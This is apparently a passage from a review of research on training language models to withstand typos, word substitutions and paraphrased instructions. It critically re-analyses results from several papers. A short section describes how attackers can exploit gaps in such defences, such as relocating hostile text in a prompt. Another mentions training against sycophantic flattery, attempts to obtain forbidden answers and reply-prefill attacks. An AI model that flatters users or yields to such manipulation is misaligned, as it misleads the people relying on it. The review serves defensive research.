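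The largest gain in the table only roughly restores the score the model had before tuning. Untuned Qwen 7B scored 54.9 on the altered BBH prompts. Clean tuning lowered this to 50.6, and the best noisy mixture, with half the instructions altered, brought it back to 54.8. When the model answered without writing out its reasoning, clean training did slightly better than fully noisy training, at 43.2 against 42.1. Llama 8B's score dropped more on altered prompts after noisy training, mostly because its score on clean prompts rose from 63.0 to 66.2. The 63.0 is odd, because the same clean-trained model scored 63.4 when a quarter of the prompts were altered.

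Alajrami and colleagues report standard deviations over three runs, but for clean MMLU prompts every tuned model's deviation is 0.0. This suggests that they repeated the evaluation and not the training. If so, the deviations do not show how much scores would vary between training runs, and the gains are small enough for that variation to matter.

The third benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems, and its noisy scores are hard to interpret. After clean training, Qwen 7B scored as follows:

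| Share of test prompts altered | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3 | 80.6 |
| 25% | 73.0 | 12.6 |
| 50% | 71.7 | 24.5 |
| 75% | 70.2 | 34.6 |
| 100% | 68.9 | 44.6 |

MMLU scores fall steadily as more of the prompts contain noise, as expected. GSM8K scores drop sharply when a quarter of the prompts are altered, then rise as the rest are altered. All four models show this pattern, and the paper does not explain it. The GSM8K scores are roughly proportional to the share of altered prompts, which is what would happen if the evaluation counted the unaltered ones as wrong. Whatever the cause, the GSM8K scores cannot support a conclusion about robustness.

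In a separate experiment, Alajrami and colleagues trained Llama 8B on instructions with shuffled words, then tested it on clean prompts. With every word shuffled, it scored 62.3 on BBH and 58.0 on GSM8K, against 60.9 and 56.0 after training on intact instructions. The differences are close to the reported variation, but the shuffling clearly did little harm. They suggest that the model may infer the task largely from the input data. If so, noisy training might work partly by teaching a model to rely less on its instructions. This alternative explanation also complicates Yan and colleagues' results.

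Some of the six methods also change what the prompt asks for. In one example, BERT changed "Which sentence has the correct adjective order" to "Which sentence has the following adjective order". Llama 70B answered the changed question wrongly even after fully noisy training, though it correctly answered a misspelt version of a similar question. Training a model to give the original answer to a changed question is a doubtful aim, since a user might mean the changed question.

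These experiments add noise to the training and test prompts with the same six methods, so they measure the benefit of training on expected noise but cannot show whether that benefit extends to unseen noise.

### Noisy requests for computer code

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, ran a larger set of comparisons on code generation. They list six base models, although two are the same CodeLlama model at different numerical precisions. They trained each one separately on a clean dataset and on 32 noisy versions of it, producing 198 tuned models.

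The noise came from nine methods in three groups. Character noise consisted of random typos, swapped letters and changed capitals. Word noise inserted synonyms, replaced words with them or changed word endings. Sentence noise translated the request into another language and back, or changed it to the past or future tense. The main results below use HumanEval, a set of Python problems, and count a program as correct if it passes the problem's tests.

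| Model | Clean accuracy, clean training (%) | Clean accuracy, noisy training (%) | Noisy accuracy, clean training (%) | Noisy accuracy, noisy training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-1B | 21.3 | 20.2 | 17.9 | 17.7 |
| StarCoderBase-3B | 25.3 | 24.3 | 23.6 | 23.8 |
| CodeGen-2B | 13.8 | 14.2 | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 35.4 | 33.0 | 25.4 | 29.3 |
| CodeLlama-7B, half precision | 37.9 | 37.5 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
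| DeepSeek-Coder | 51.5 | 50.0 | 45.2 | 42.4 |

Most of the improvement came from tuning the models at all, whether on clean or noisy instructions. The base models averaged 6.2 per cent on noisy prompts, compared with 26.3 after clean training and 26.8 after noisy training. The performance drop rate, or relative degradation in the study's terms, fell from 78.2 per cent to 12.8 with clean training and 8.2 with noisy training.

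The last of those improvements overstates the benefit of adding noise. Compared with clean training, noisy training reduced the average drop in accuracy from clean to noisy prompts from 4.6 points to 3.1. About a point of that reduction came from lower accuracy on clean prompts, and only half a point from higher accuracy on noisy ones. CodeLlama's gain was more useful, because its accuracy on noisy prompts rose by 3.9 points at full precision. DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest model, lost accuracy on both kinds of prompt and became less robust.

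The same problem appears when training and testing use a single kind of character noise. StarCoderBase-1B scored 17.5 per cent on random typos after clean training, but 16.8 per cent after training on random typos. Its drop rate still fell from 17.8 to 9.2 per cent, because its clean accuracy had fallen from 21.3 to 18.5 per cent. Some benefits did transfer between kinds of character noise. Training on typos or on swapped letters raised accuracy on changed capitals from 14.8 per cent to 16.0 and 16.3 per cent respectively, about as high as training on changed capitals did.

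Most of the study's single-noise models faced only noise from their own group. For StarCoderBase-1B, however, Liu and colleagues also report tests across groups:

| Test prompts | Clean training | Character noise | Word noise | Sentence noise | All nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 21.3 | 17.9 | 17.1 | 20.7 | 20.2 |
| Character noise | 14.3 | 15.6 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Word noise | 18.4 | 15.2 | 16.5 | 17.6 | 18.5 |
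| Sentence noise | 18.9 | 16.6 | 16.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 |

Training on the mixture gave the best results on character and word noise and the second best on sentence noise, as supporters of mixed-noise training would hope. Training on character or word noise alone often did worse than training on clean data, and word-noise training did worse even on word noise. Sentence-level training, the closest of the three to paraphrasing, helped a little with character noise but not with word noise. These results come from one small model on 161 problems, so differences of about a point could easily be chance.

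Across the six models, altering 50 to 70 per cent of the training requests gave the best balance between robustness and accuracy. Altering more could still improve robustness, but it reduced accuracy further.

### Training losses built around noise

The studies above mostly add noisy examples and leave the training objective unchanged. Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing NLU in Large Language Models Using Adversarial Noisy Instruction Tuning*, also add a disturbance inside the model. They damage each instruction in one of six ways: cutting it short, shuffling words, inserting words, replacing words, adding irrelevant material, or making the request ambiguous. They leave the input intact and train the model to give the original answer.

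Their method then measures how far the noisy instructions have moved from the originals, either by counting word edits or by comparing vectors from a separate embedding model. The average for the dataset is a distortion score β. During training, the method makes a small random change to the vectors that represent the prompt, scaled by 1 − β. It then adjusts the change in the direction that most increases the loss, within a fixed limit. If δ is the resulting change, the total loss is:

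- Total loss = loss on the noisy prompt + λ × loss on the noisy prompt with δ added

The scaling keeps the two kinds of noise from becoming too severe when combined. The initial change has 0.8 of its full strength when β is 0.2, and 0.4 when β is 0.6.

When distortion was measured by word edits, the best of the six noise types improved F1 scores by between 0.2 and 3.2 points across three models and eight datasets. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds. Llama-2 gained the most, rising from 42.2 to 45.4 at extracting relationships from scientific text. Choosing the best noise type after seeing the scores makes the gains look larger than a developer should expect. The main results also measure task performance without comparing clean and noisy instructions, so they support the regularisation argument better than the claim that the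 models learned to withstand noise.

*Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (Qiang, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence for direct exposure. It studies voice assistants, which must identify what a speaker wants and pick out details such as a time or date. The noise consisted of sound-alike words, synonyms and paraphrases of the user's request. Sound-alikes imitate speech-recognition errors. For example, "give me more lite" becomes "give mi moore lite".

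Their loss has three parts:

- Total loss = λ₁ × loss on the clean request + λ₂ × loss on the noisy request + λ₃ × JS

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the model's output probabilities differ between the clean and noisy requests. It is the mean of the two distributions' KL divergences from their average. If the model gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the clean request, and 0.6 and 0.4 for the noisy one, the average is 0.75 and 0.25 and JS is about 0.06. Unlike KL divergence, JS does not depend on which request comes first.

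They measured each part's contribution on Llama 7B with MASSIVE, a dataset of assistant requests. The figures are performance drop rates, so lower is better.

| Noise | Task | Clean training (%) | With JS only (%) | With noisy examples only (%) | With both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound-alikes | intent | 16.67 | 15.74 | 8.95 | 8.74 |
| Sound-alikes | details | 40.75 | 32.80 | 18.44 | 15.41 |
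| Synonyms | intent | 13.94 | 12.11 | 5.59 | 3.74 |
| Synonyms | details | 9.72 | 7.83 | 5.13 | 1.44 |
| Paraphrases | intent | 8.62 | 7.79 | 5.92 | 3.69 |
| Paraphrases | details | 16.14 | 15.10 | 8.89 | 6.36 |

The full method removed an average of 59 per cent of the drop on intents and 69 per cent on details. Most of the improvement came from noisy examples with correct answers, and the consistency term added little without them. Sun and colleagues found nearly the opposite with paraphrases, which hardly helped until they added a consistency term. Their tests covered a wide range of tasks, whereas an assistant has a fixed set of intents and its training examples closely resemble the test requests. Training directly on noisy examples may work best in narrow systems like this.

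Qiang and colleagues report the gains from training as drop rates, without the accuracies used to calculate them, so it is unclear whether any of the improvement came from lower clean accuracy, as it did in the code study. They also report results separately for each kind of noise and do not test a model trained on synonyms on sound-alikes, or the reverse.

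## Whether a defence trained on one kind of noise fails on others

Yan and colleagues' argument holds only if noise-specific training fails on noise outside the developer's list. The direct way to check this is to train a separate model on each kind of noise, then test every model on every kind. Belinkov and Bisk (2017) did this in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* for systems that translate French, German and Czech talks into English.

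Their main model built a vector for each word from its letters, using filters that respond to short runs of letters. They trained one copy on clean text and the others on text damaged in one of five ways, altering every word to which the noise could apply:

- Swap: exchange two neighbouring letters inside the word ("noise" becomes "nosie")
- Middle scramble: shuffle every letter except the first and last ("nisoe")
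- Full scramble: shuffle all the letters ("iones")
- Keyboard typo: replace one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("noide")
- Natural error: use a misspelling that somebody really made, if the collection has one for that word

The scores are in BLEU, which compares a machine's translation with a human one. It finds the share of the machine's words that also occur in the human version (p₁), then does the same for runs of two, three and four words:

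- BLEU = 100 × length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The penalty lowers the score of translations that are too short. With no penalty, shares of 0.70, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.25 give a BLEU of about 42, close to the French model's score on clean text. These are the main French results:

| Training text | Clean | Swap | Middle scramble | Full scramble | Keyboard typo | Natural error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
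| Clean | 42.5 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Swap | 39.0 | 42.6 | 33.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| Middle scramble | 42.5 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 18.2 |
| Full scramble | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.1 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard typo | 38.5 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Natural error | 28.8 | 12.5 | 8.4 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Full scramble and keyboard | 39.2 | 38.9 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 18.7 |
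| Full scramble, keyboard and natural | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on full scrambles almost removed the damage from scrambles, but it lowered the score on keyboard typos from 8.3 to 3.1. The same thing happened in German (6.4 to 3.0) and Czech (7.1 to 3.7). Training on keyboard typos did not help with scrambles.

The model's filters suggest why. After training on full scrambles, the weights within each filter were nearly equal, so the filters roughly averaged the letters and ignored their order. This works on both scrambled and clean words because they contain the same letters. A keyboard typo changes which letters the word contains, and a model that ignores order has little other information for recognising the word.

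Belinkov and Bisk also built a model that ignores letter order by averaging the letters in each word. Without noise training, it scored 34.3 on French whether or not the words were scrambled, but only 4.3 on keyboard typos. This matters for the meaning-based argument for paraphrase training, because a model can learn to ignore one kind of change without learning to respond only to meaning.

The size of these failures probably doesn't carry over to current language models. The translation models were trained on a few million words, and the noise-trained ones saw almost no clean text. Pretraining exposes a large language model to many misspellings before robustness training starts.

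### When the training noise contains the test noise

Scrambles are the exception in the table. Training on full scrambles also protected the model against swaps and middle scrambles, but training on either of those gave it no protection against full scrambles.

A middle scramble can produce any swap, and a full scramble can produce any middle scramble, so training on full scrambles also exposes a model to the two milder kinds. But swaps and middle scrambles never move the first or last letter, so training on them doesn't expose a model to words that begin or end with the wrong letter.

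The partial success of swap training on middle scrambles (33.6) also fits this explanation. A four-letter word has only two inner letters, so swapping them is the same as scrambling them. The three inner letters of a five-letter word can be rearranged in five new ways, two of which are single swaps.

This suggests a general account: robustness transfers when the training noise contains the new noise or closely resembles it. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested a version of this on image classifiers. They trained models on 512 combinations of nine basic alterations, such as shifting an image or changing its colours, and tested them on 15 kinds of corruption. For each pairing they calculated:

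- Distance = the smallest value of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖ over the training alterations a

Here f is the average change that an alteration makes to an image's vector inside a trained network, and c stands for samples of the test corruption. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so a smaller distance went with a lower error. Shifting images helped with motion blur, for example, because overlaid copies of a shifted image look blurred, but colour changes did not help. Methods designed for robustness did much worse on new corruptions chosen to be far from the standard ones.

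The distance depends on the nearest training alteration, not the average one. Mintun and colleagues mixed motion blur with impulse noise (stray bright and dark pixels) in varying proportions across the training images. Error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the images contained it. If text behaves the same way, developers using mixed-noise training could protect a model against a rare kind of noise by adding a few examples of it.

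Training on noise can also help a model withstand more severe noise than it was trained on. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained a small transformer to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. After clean training, it still got half its answers right with 40 per cent of the numbers corrupted. After further training with half the numbers corrupted, it could do this with 90 per cent corrupted, and clean accuracy barely changed (0.997 against 0.999). Training with more corruption than that gave worse results, and training at 90 per cent corruption cut clean accuracy to 0.600.

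This differs from scrambling, where mild scrambles did not prepare a model for full ones. Corrupting more numbers repeats the same operation in more places, whereas a full scramble makes a change that milder scrambles never make. When Garg and Beck tried corruption training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no single severity was best, and the gains varied with the task and the type of noise.

### Natural errors and the incomplete list

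None of the French models trained only on artificial noise handled natural errors well. They scored between 16.4 and 18.7, while the model trained on clean text scored 17.4. Spelling correction did not solve the problem either. Google's spelling suggestions raised Google Translate's score on misspelt French only from 16.7 to 21.4, compared with 43.3 on clean text, and lowered its score on misspelt Czech.

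Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors. In 34 per cent, the writer had spelt a word as it sounds, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem". In another 32 per cent, the writer had left out letters, as in "Babysiter". The rest included wrong verb endings, swapped keys and added letters. The artificial noise used for training contained neither spelling by sound nor omissions, the two most common types of human error.

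Training on natural errors did work, with a score of 36.0, but it lowered the clean score from 42.5 to 28.8. The result somewhat overstates the gain because the training and test errors came from the same collection, so the training data already included some of the test misspellings.

These results seem to support Yan and colleagues' premise that developers cannot list the noise a deployed model will receive. But Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, showed that a better list can help considerably. They left 60 per cent of the training words clean and randomly deleted, inserted, substituted or swapped a letter in each of the rest. They then tested the models on natural errors they had kept out of training.

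With as many natural errors as the collection allowed, the German score rose from 12.5 to 23.3. That recovered half of what the errors had cost, while the clean score fell by only 0.7. French recovered 28 per cent and Czech about 20 per cent. The researchers also trained German models on each edit alone, and on the mixture with one edit left out:

| Edit | BLEU on natural errors, this edit alone | BLEU on natural errors, the other three edits |
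|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.4 | 15.0 |
| Insertion | 15.0 | 18.8 |
| Substitution | 12.0 | 20.2 |
| Swap | 14.0 | 23.1 |

Deletion mattered most, as the containment account predicts, because the errors often leave out a letter. Karpukhin and colleagues explain it slightly differently: deletions and insertions change the distances between letters, which trains the filters to tolerate shifts in position. Both explanations could be true. Substitution is harder to explain, since it didn't help on its own but added three points in the mixture.

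A list of noise types therefore doesn't need to contain every error that users will make. Four simple edits covered many unlisted misspellings, but they had no clear effect on French and English Reddit posts, where scores moved by half a point in either direction. Those posts differ from standard text mainly in their new words, emoticons, borrowed terms and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique", and random letter edits rarely produce anything similar.

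Collecting real errors doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, a 2025 study, gathered more than 40,000 typos from Wikipedia's edit history but found few in proper nouns, which editors seldom misspell. A defence that works for English may also not be enough for other languages. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* found that models withstood typos better in languages that have plentiful training data and use the Latin script.

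### Noise in requests to a voice assistant

*Towards Robust and Generalizable Training* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared artificial training noise with noise written by people. The task was slot filling, in which a model picks out details such as a hotel's name from a request. Workers had rewritten the test requests with typos, speech-recognition errors, paraphrases, extra words (verbosity) or fewer words (simplification).

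The table shows the share of the lost F1 score that each type of training recovered in an LSTM, an older kind of network. A negative number means the training lowered the score.

| Training noise | Typos (%) | Speech errors (%) | Paraphrase (%) | Verbosity (%) | Simplification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random character edits | 38.1 | 14.6 | −3.9 | 7.4 | 22.2 |
| Sound-alike words | 19.7 | 11.7 | 15.6 | 5.1 | 18.2 |
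| Synonyms | 5.1 | 10.2 | 15.6 | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| Deleted words | 3.5 | 8.0 | 15.6 | 7.4 | 16.2 |
| Inserted words | 6.3 | −2.2 | 1.3 | −2.2 | 3.0 |

Training on character edits helped most with typos but lowered paraphrase scores by 0.3 points. With BERT in place of the simpler word vectors, it still recovered 36.4 per cent of the typo loss but lowered scores on paraphrase, verbosity and simplification by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Typo training is therefore a poor defence against rewording, but it does far less harm here than in the translation experiment.

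The other rows complicate the idea that training protects only against its own kind of noise. Training on character edits recovered more of the loss from simplification than training on word deletion, even though the researchers chose word deletion to imitate simplification. Training on word insertion did not help against verbosity. Two kinds of noise can fit the same description and still produce very different text. For example, a person who speaks at length does not insert random words. The containment account therefore has to be based on a comparison of the altered texts rather than the names of the noise types.

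Liu and colleagues also tested defences that disturb the model's internal vectors and so assume less about the noise. In the LSTM, pushing the vectors in the direction that most increased the training loss recovered 32.5 per cent of the performance lost to paraphrases. With BERT, the same method made performance on paraphrases slightly worse. On another dataset, combining this method with character edits recovered 48 per cent of the performance lost when irrelevant text was added to the request, even though neither part of the training involved added text. This is good evidence that some defences transfer, although we can't tell from it how much the character edits contributed.

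### Separate repairs for twenty kinds of noise

A method called CREME appears to offer much broader protection. In *Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used it to repair two code-writing models, CodeLlama-7b and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and reported gains on all 20 types of perturbation they tested. The types range from repeated letters to rephrased sentences, and three of them each combine two of the others.

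CREME needs only one prompt and a damaged version of it. It first runs the damaged prompt repeatedly, each time replacing the hidden states at one layer with those from the clean prompt. The layer where this restores the most correct programs becomes the target. CREME then adjusts one weight matrix in that layer to reduce:

- Total loss = distance(damaged, clean) + 0.1 × distance(clean after editing, clean before editing)

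The distances are mean squared differences between hidden states. The first term penalises distance between the damaged prompt and the clean one, and the second penalises changes in how the model handles clean prompts. Accuracy on clean prompts changed by no more than one percentage point.

The main measure is the share of lost accuracy that the edit restores on other prompts. For example, a model that passes 60 per cent of tests on clean prompts and 20 per cent on damaged ones has lost 40 points. If the edit raises the second figure to 32 per cent, it restores 12 of those points, or 30 per cent. The actual average over all 20 types of noise was also 30 per cent. Rephrased sentences had the lowest average, at 16 per cent.

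CREME edits the model using one example of a perturbation, and each edit was tested only on other prompts with the same perturbation. The 20 gains therefore come from separate repairs and do not show whether a repair for typos helps with synonyms. The test prompts may also exaggerate the gains. The researchers kept only prompts where noise had lowered the pass rate by at least 30 points, and some of these unusually bad results would improve on a second run without any repair.

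Repairs for one kind of noise might not transfer completely to others, because CREME does not always choose the same layer to edit. In Qwen, it chose layer 17 for most kinds of noise, but often chose layer 26 for the group containing keyboard typos, synonyms and grammatical changes. An edit at one of those layers might miss damage at the other. The researchers could have tested this directly by running each edited model on the other 19 types of noise.

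### What is known about large language models

Few experiments train a large language model on one kind of instruction noise and test it on others. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, for example, the standard test for each single-noise model used only clean prompts and noise from the level it was trained on.

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) gives a reason to expect more transfer. It found that details such as replacing spaces with tabs had only a minor effect on performance, and it suggests that different perturbations are largely equivalent ways of adding noise. If so, training on one kind might help with all of them. However, *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) points out that two perturbations can change a model's output by similar amounts while disrupting different internal representations, and that existing evaluations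 provide little evidence about whether the effects are shared.

The closest modern equivalent of the translation table deals with manipulation rather than noise. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) trained Gemma-3-27B-IT to behave consistently under one threat and tested it on others. The threats included flattery of the user's opinions, attempts to obtain forbidden answers, and attacks that supply the beginning of the model's reply. Training against one threat also protected against another when both required the same correction, but it could backfire when they required opposite corrections.

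Instruction noise looks favourable by this standard, since the right response to any harmless perturbation is to do the original task. But different kinds of noise can require conflicting steps. A model must use the unfamiliar letters in "clahsify" as evidence about the task, but ignore those in a random string. Training on random strings alone could plausibly teach a model to discard misspelt words, although a model that can tell the two apart would handle both.

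### Trade-offs between kinds of robustness

In some cases no model can withstand two kinds of perturbation at once. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved this for a simple classification problem. Suppose that the correct label is +1 or −1, and that a model can use two sources of information:

- one strong feature, which usually equals the label
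- 100 weak features, each averaging 0.2 in the label's direction with a standard deviation of 1

The weak features are unreliable individually, but when the label is +1 their sum averages 20 with a standard deviation of 10, so its sign is right about 98 per cent of the time. Now consider two attacks on a typical example with the label +1:

| Attack | Strong feature | Sum of weak features |
|---|---|---|
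| Change every feature by up to 0.4 | 1 falls to 0.6 | 20 falls to −20 |
| Change the features by up to 2 in total | 1 falls to −1 | 20 falls to 18 |

A model that relies on the strong feature withstands the first attack but fails under the second, while a model that relies on the weak features does the reverse. Tramèr and Boneh proved that combining the features doesn't help. Averaged over the two attacks, every possible model is wrong at least half the time, so none does better than always giving the same answer.

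The proof shows that such conflicts can exist, but it doesn't establish that typos and synonyms conflict in this way. On real images the conflict was milder, and models trained against several attacks usually made 5 to 10 per cent more errors than models trained against only one. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measured how training against each of 21 image attacks affected robustness to the others, and found that the losses slightly outweighed the gains.

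In text experiments, training on more than one kind of noise has lowered scores less. On both full scrambles and keyboard typos, the French translation model trained on the two together scored within a point of the model trained on that kind alone. Adding natural errors to the training lowered its scores on the first two by another two or three points, but gave the best average over all six tests, at 35.7. The harm that scramble training did to scores on keyboard typos was therefore avoidable, since a single model could learn to handle both.

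Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025), in *destroR*, found a similar advantage for broad training in Bangla sentiment classifiers. BAE, an attack that substitutes words, succeeded 56.2 per cent of the time against classifiers trained on paraphrases, 54.8 per cent against those trained on text translated into English and back, and 51.7 per cent against those trained on all the researchers' attack families. They also concluded that training on one attack protects against others, but their figures cannot establish this because they did not include a model trained without attacks for comparison.

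Mixing kinds of noise in training could still make learning harder, even where one model can handle them all. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, found that different wordings of a prompt pushed 57 to 64 per cent of a model's parameters in conflicting directions during training, so paraphrases can cause this problem too.

### When an adversary chooses the noise

A gap in a defence matters less when noise is accidental than when an attacker chooses it. Suppose a model is 90 per cent accurate on most kinds of noise but 40 per cent accurate on keyboard typos. If 2 per cent of requests contain such typos, its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 90 + 0.02 × 40, or 89 per cent. An attacker who discovers the weakness can send only requests with keyboard typos and reduce accuracy to 40 per cent.

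An attacker can also choose the noise separately for each request. If typos and synonyms each cause errors on 10 per cent of requests, and no request is affected by both, the attacker can make the model fail on 20 per cent. Tramèr and Boneh therefore distinguish the average error over several kinds of perturbation from the error when an adversary picks the worst kind for each input. The worst-case error is always at least as high as the average. They also showed that an attacker can sometimes raise the error further by combining weaker versions of two perturbations, even against a model that withstands each one separately.

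Attackers may be able to get around a defence by changing only where they put the hostile text. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that language models trained against a strong automated attack also resisted a weaker one. But when the attacker moved the hostile text to the front of the prompt, the protection did not transfer effectively at any model size.

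## What the paraphrase-only experiment found

The case for paraphrase-only training depends on the claim that a model trained on rewordings will also cope better with typos and other damage. Yan and colleagues tested this by comparing three models. The first was Alpaca, with 7 billion parameters. The second, the control, was Alpaca after further training on their 52,000 entries and the paraphrases, using only the ordinary generation loss. The third was CoIN, trained on the same data for the same number of steps, with the contrastive loss added.

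All three answered questions from ten datasets in GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests. The datasets had appeared in training, but every test instruction had new wording. The researchers used up to 300 examples from each dataset and six instructions at each level of noise. For the first three kinds of noise, they altered six clean instructions, using DeepWordBug to add typos, TextFooler to substitute words, and a random string of ten characters added to the end. The paraphrases came from a separate pool, one for each of the six languages PromptBench had passed its prompts through.

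| Instructions | Alpaca (%) | Control (%) | CoIN (%) | CoIN's gain over the control (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 52.0 | 69.2 | 71.1 | 1.9 |
| Typos | 46.3 | 65.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 |
| Word substitution | 45.0 | 63.1 | 67.5 | 4.4 |
| Random strings | 50.4 | 65.8 | 68.8 | 3.0 |
| Paraphrases | 52.7 | 67.9 | 69.4 | 1.5 |

CoIN beat the control at every level. The abstract by Yan and colleagues reports an average gain of 2.5 points, but the five gains in the table average 2.9. The gains in their breakdown by task also average 2.9 when weighted by the number of datasets in each task, and the gains on the four kinds of noise, excluding clean instructions, average 3.2. The paper doesn't explain the 2.5 figure. The published results support 2.9, though the difference is too small to change any conclusion.

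### How much of the gain is resistance to noise

CoIN was also better on clean instructions, so part of its advantage on noisy ones has nothing to do with noise. The accuracy drop separates the two. With typos, it is 3.6 points for the control and 71.1 − 69.4 = 1.7 for CoIN. The gain on noisy instructions is then the sum of two parts:

- Gain on noisy instructions = gain on clean instructions + reduction in the accuracy drop
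- For typos: 3.8 = 1.9 + 1.9

| Noise | Drop, Alpaca | Drop, control | Drop, CoIN | Reduction from control to CoIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 5.7 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Word substitution | 7.0 | 6.1 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Random strings | 1.6 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Paraphrases | −0.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 | −0.4 |

CoIN roughly halved the drop from typos. It cut the drop from word substitutions by two-fifths and the drop from random strings by a third. However, random strings are a mild form of distractor text, and Alpaca withstood them better than either retrained model. The training data contained none of these kinds of noise, so this appears to be the transfer that Yan and colleagues hoped for.

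Scores improved least on paraphrases, the only kind of variation in the training data, and the drop from clean instructions to paraphrases grew slightly. There are two benign reasons for this. The control lost only 1.3 points to paraphrases, which left little to recover. The paraphrases also don't correspond one to one with the six clean instructions, so the drop partly reflects differences between the two sets, one of which may be easier. Alpaca scored higher on the paraphrases than on the clean instructions.

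The clean instructions were also new to the model, so both rows of the first table measure accuracy on fluent, unfamiliar wording. The contrastive loss added 1.5 to 1.9 points on this kind of variation, which it was trained for, and 3.0 to 4.4 points on instructions with kinds of damage it had never seen. The theory behind the method doesn't easily explain this difference. If the model had learned from paraphrases to act on meaning, and accuracy on typos had improved as a side effect, accuracy on paraphrases should probably have improved at least as much. The results fit better with the alternative raised earlier, that the loss taught the model to rely less on the instruction and more on the input. Yan and colleagues didn't run the two-task test that would distinguish the two explanations.

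### What the control isolates

The control was also trained on the paraphrases, so comparing it with CoIN cannot show how much they help. The control's accuracy was 15 to 19 points higher than Alpaca's, a difference several times the effect of CoIN's loss, but this gain could come from the paraphrases, from training on the tested tasks, or from both. Separating the two would require another model trained on the same examples with only one wording each.

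Sadrieh's (2026) master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, supplies that comparison for newer models. Sadrieh trained two Llama and two Qwen models on 48 datasets with human-written instructions and tested them on 11 datasets whose tasks were not in the training data. Scores measured the overlap between the generated and correct answers. Models trained on several wordings of each task scored 1.4 to 4.1 points higher than models trained on only the first wording. They also trained for several times as many steps, although Sadrieh reports that longer training brought no gain in early trials. Paraphrases therefore seem to help with new wording even without a special loss function. The thesis did not test typos, so it doesn't show whether that benefit extends to damaged text.

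Yan and colleagues also had no model trained on typos. Their experiment therefore cannot show how much protection a developer loses by leaving typos out of training, or support their preference for paraphrases over noise-specific training.

The best evidence that the loss itself caused the improvement comes from the runs that varied λ, which limits the weight of the contrastive term. These are the average accuracies:

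| λ | Typos (%) | Word substitution (%) | Random strings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (no contrastive loss) | 65.6 | 63.1 | 65.8 |
| 1 | 65.2 | 63.0 | 66.0 |
| 10 | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.2 |
| 100 | 68.6 | 65.9 | 68.8 |
| 1,000 | 69.4 | 67.5 | 68.8 |
| 10,000 | 68.5 | 67.4 | 69.1 |
| 100 million | 65.0 | 64.1 | 67.5 |

Accuracy rises with the weight λ up to about 1,000 and falls when λ is extremely large. One lucky training run would not produce such a regular pattern across six models. Yan and colleagues chose λ = 1,000 using these same scores, but the neighbouring settings do nearly as well, so the choice did not create the effect.

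### Large standard deviations and a few influential datasets

The averages come with standard deviations of around ten points. On typos, for example, the control scored 65.6 ± 11.7 and CoIN 69.4 ± 9.8. Most of this spread comes from some datasets being easier than others. CoIN's accuracy on typos ranges from 58.7 per cent on QNLI, which asks whether a passage answers a question, to 91.1 on SST2, which asks whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative. The ten dataset averages alone have a standard deviation of 9.1, close to the reported 9.8. The large spread therefore does not by itself make CoIN's 3.8-point gain negligible, and its narrower spread is not quite the sign of lower sensitivity to wording that Yan and colleagues present it as.

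Sensitivity to wording shows up in the spread across the six instructions within a dataset. Yan and colleagues give this by type of task:

| Task | Datasets | Accuracy, control (%) | Accuracy, CoIN (%) | Spread, control (points) | Spread, CoIN (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 1 | 89.0 | 90.4 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Logical relation between texts | 6 | 64.4 | 66.1 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 2 | 63.0 | 68.5 | 11.0 | 5.9 |
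| Grammar | 1 | 62.0 | 68.4 | 9.2 | 3.9 |

Weighted by the number of datasets, the typical spread fell from 5.8 points to 4.0. The grammar dataset and the two about sentence meaning account for nearly nine-tenths of that reduction and about 60 per cent of the gain in accuracy. The spread hardly changed on the six datasets about logical relations, three of which are versions of a single dataset called MNLI.

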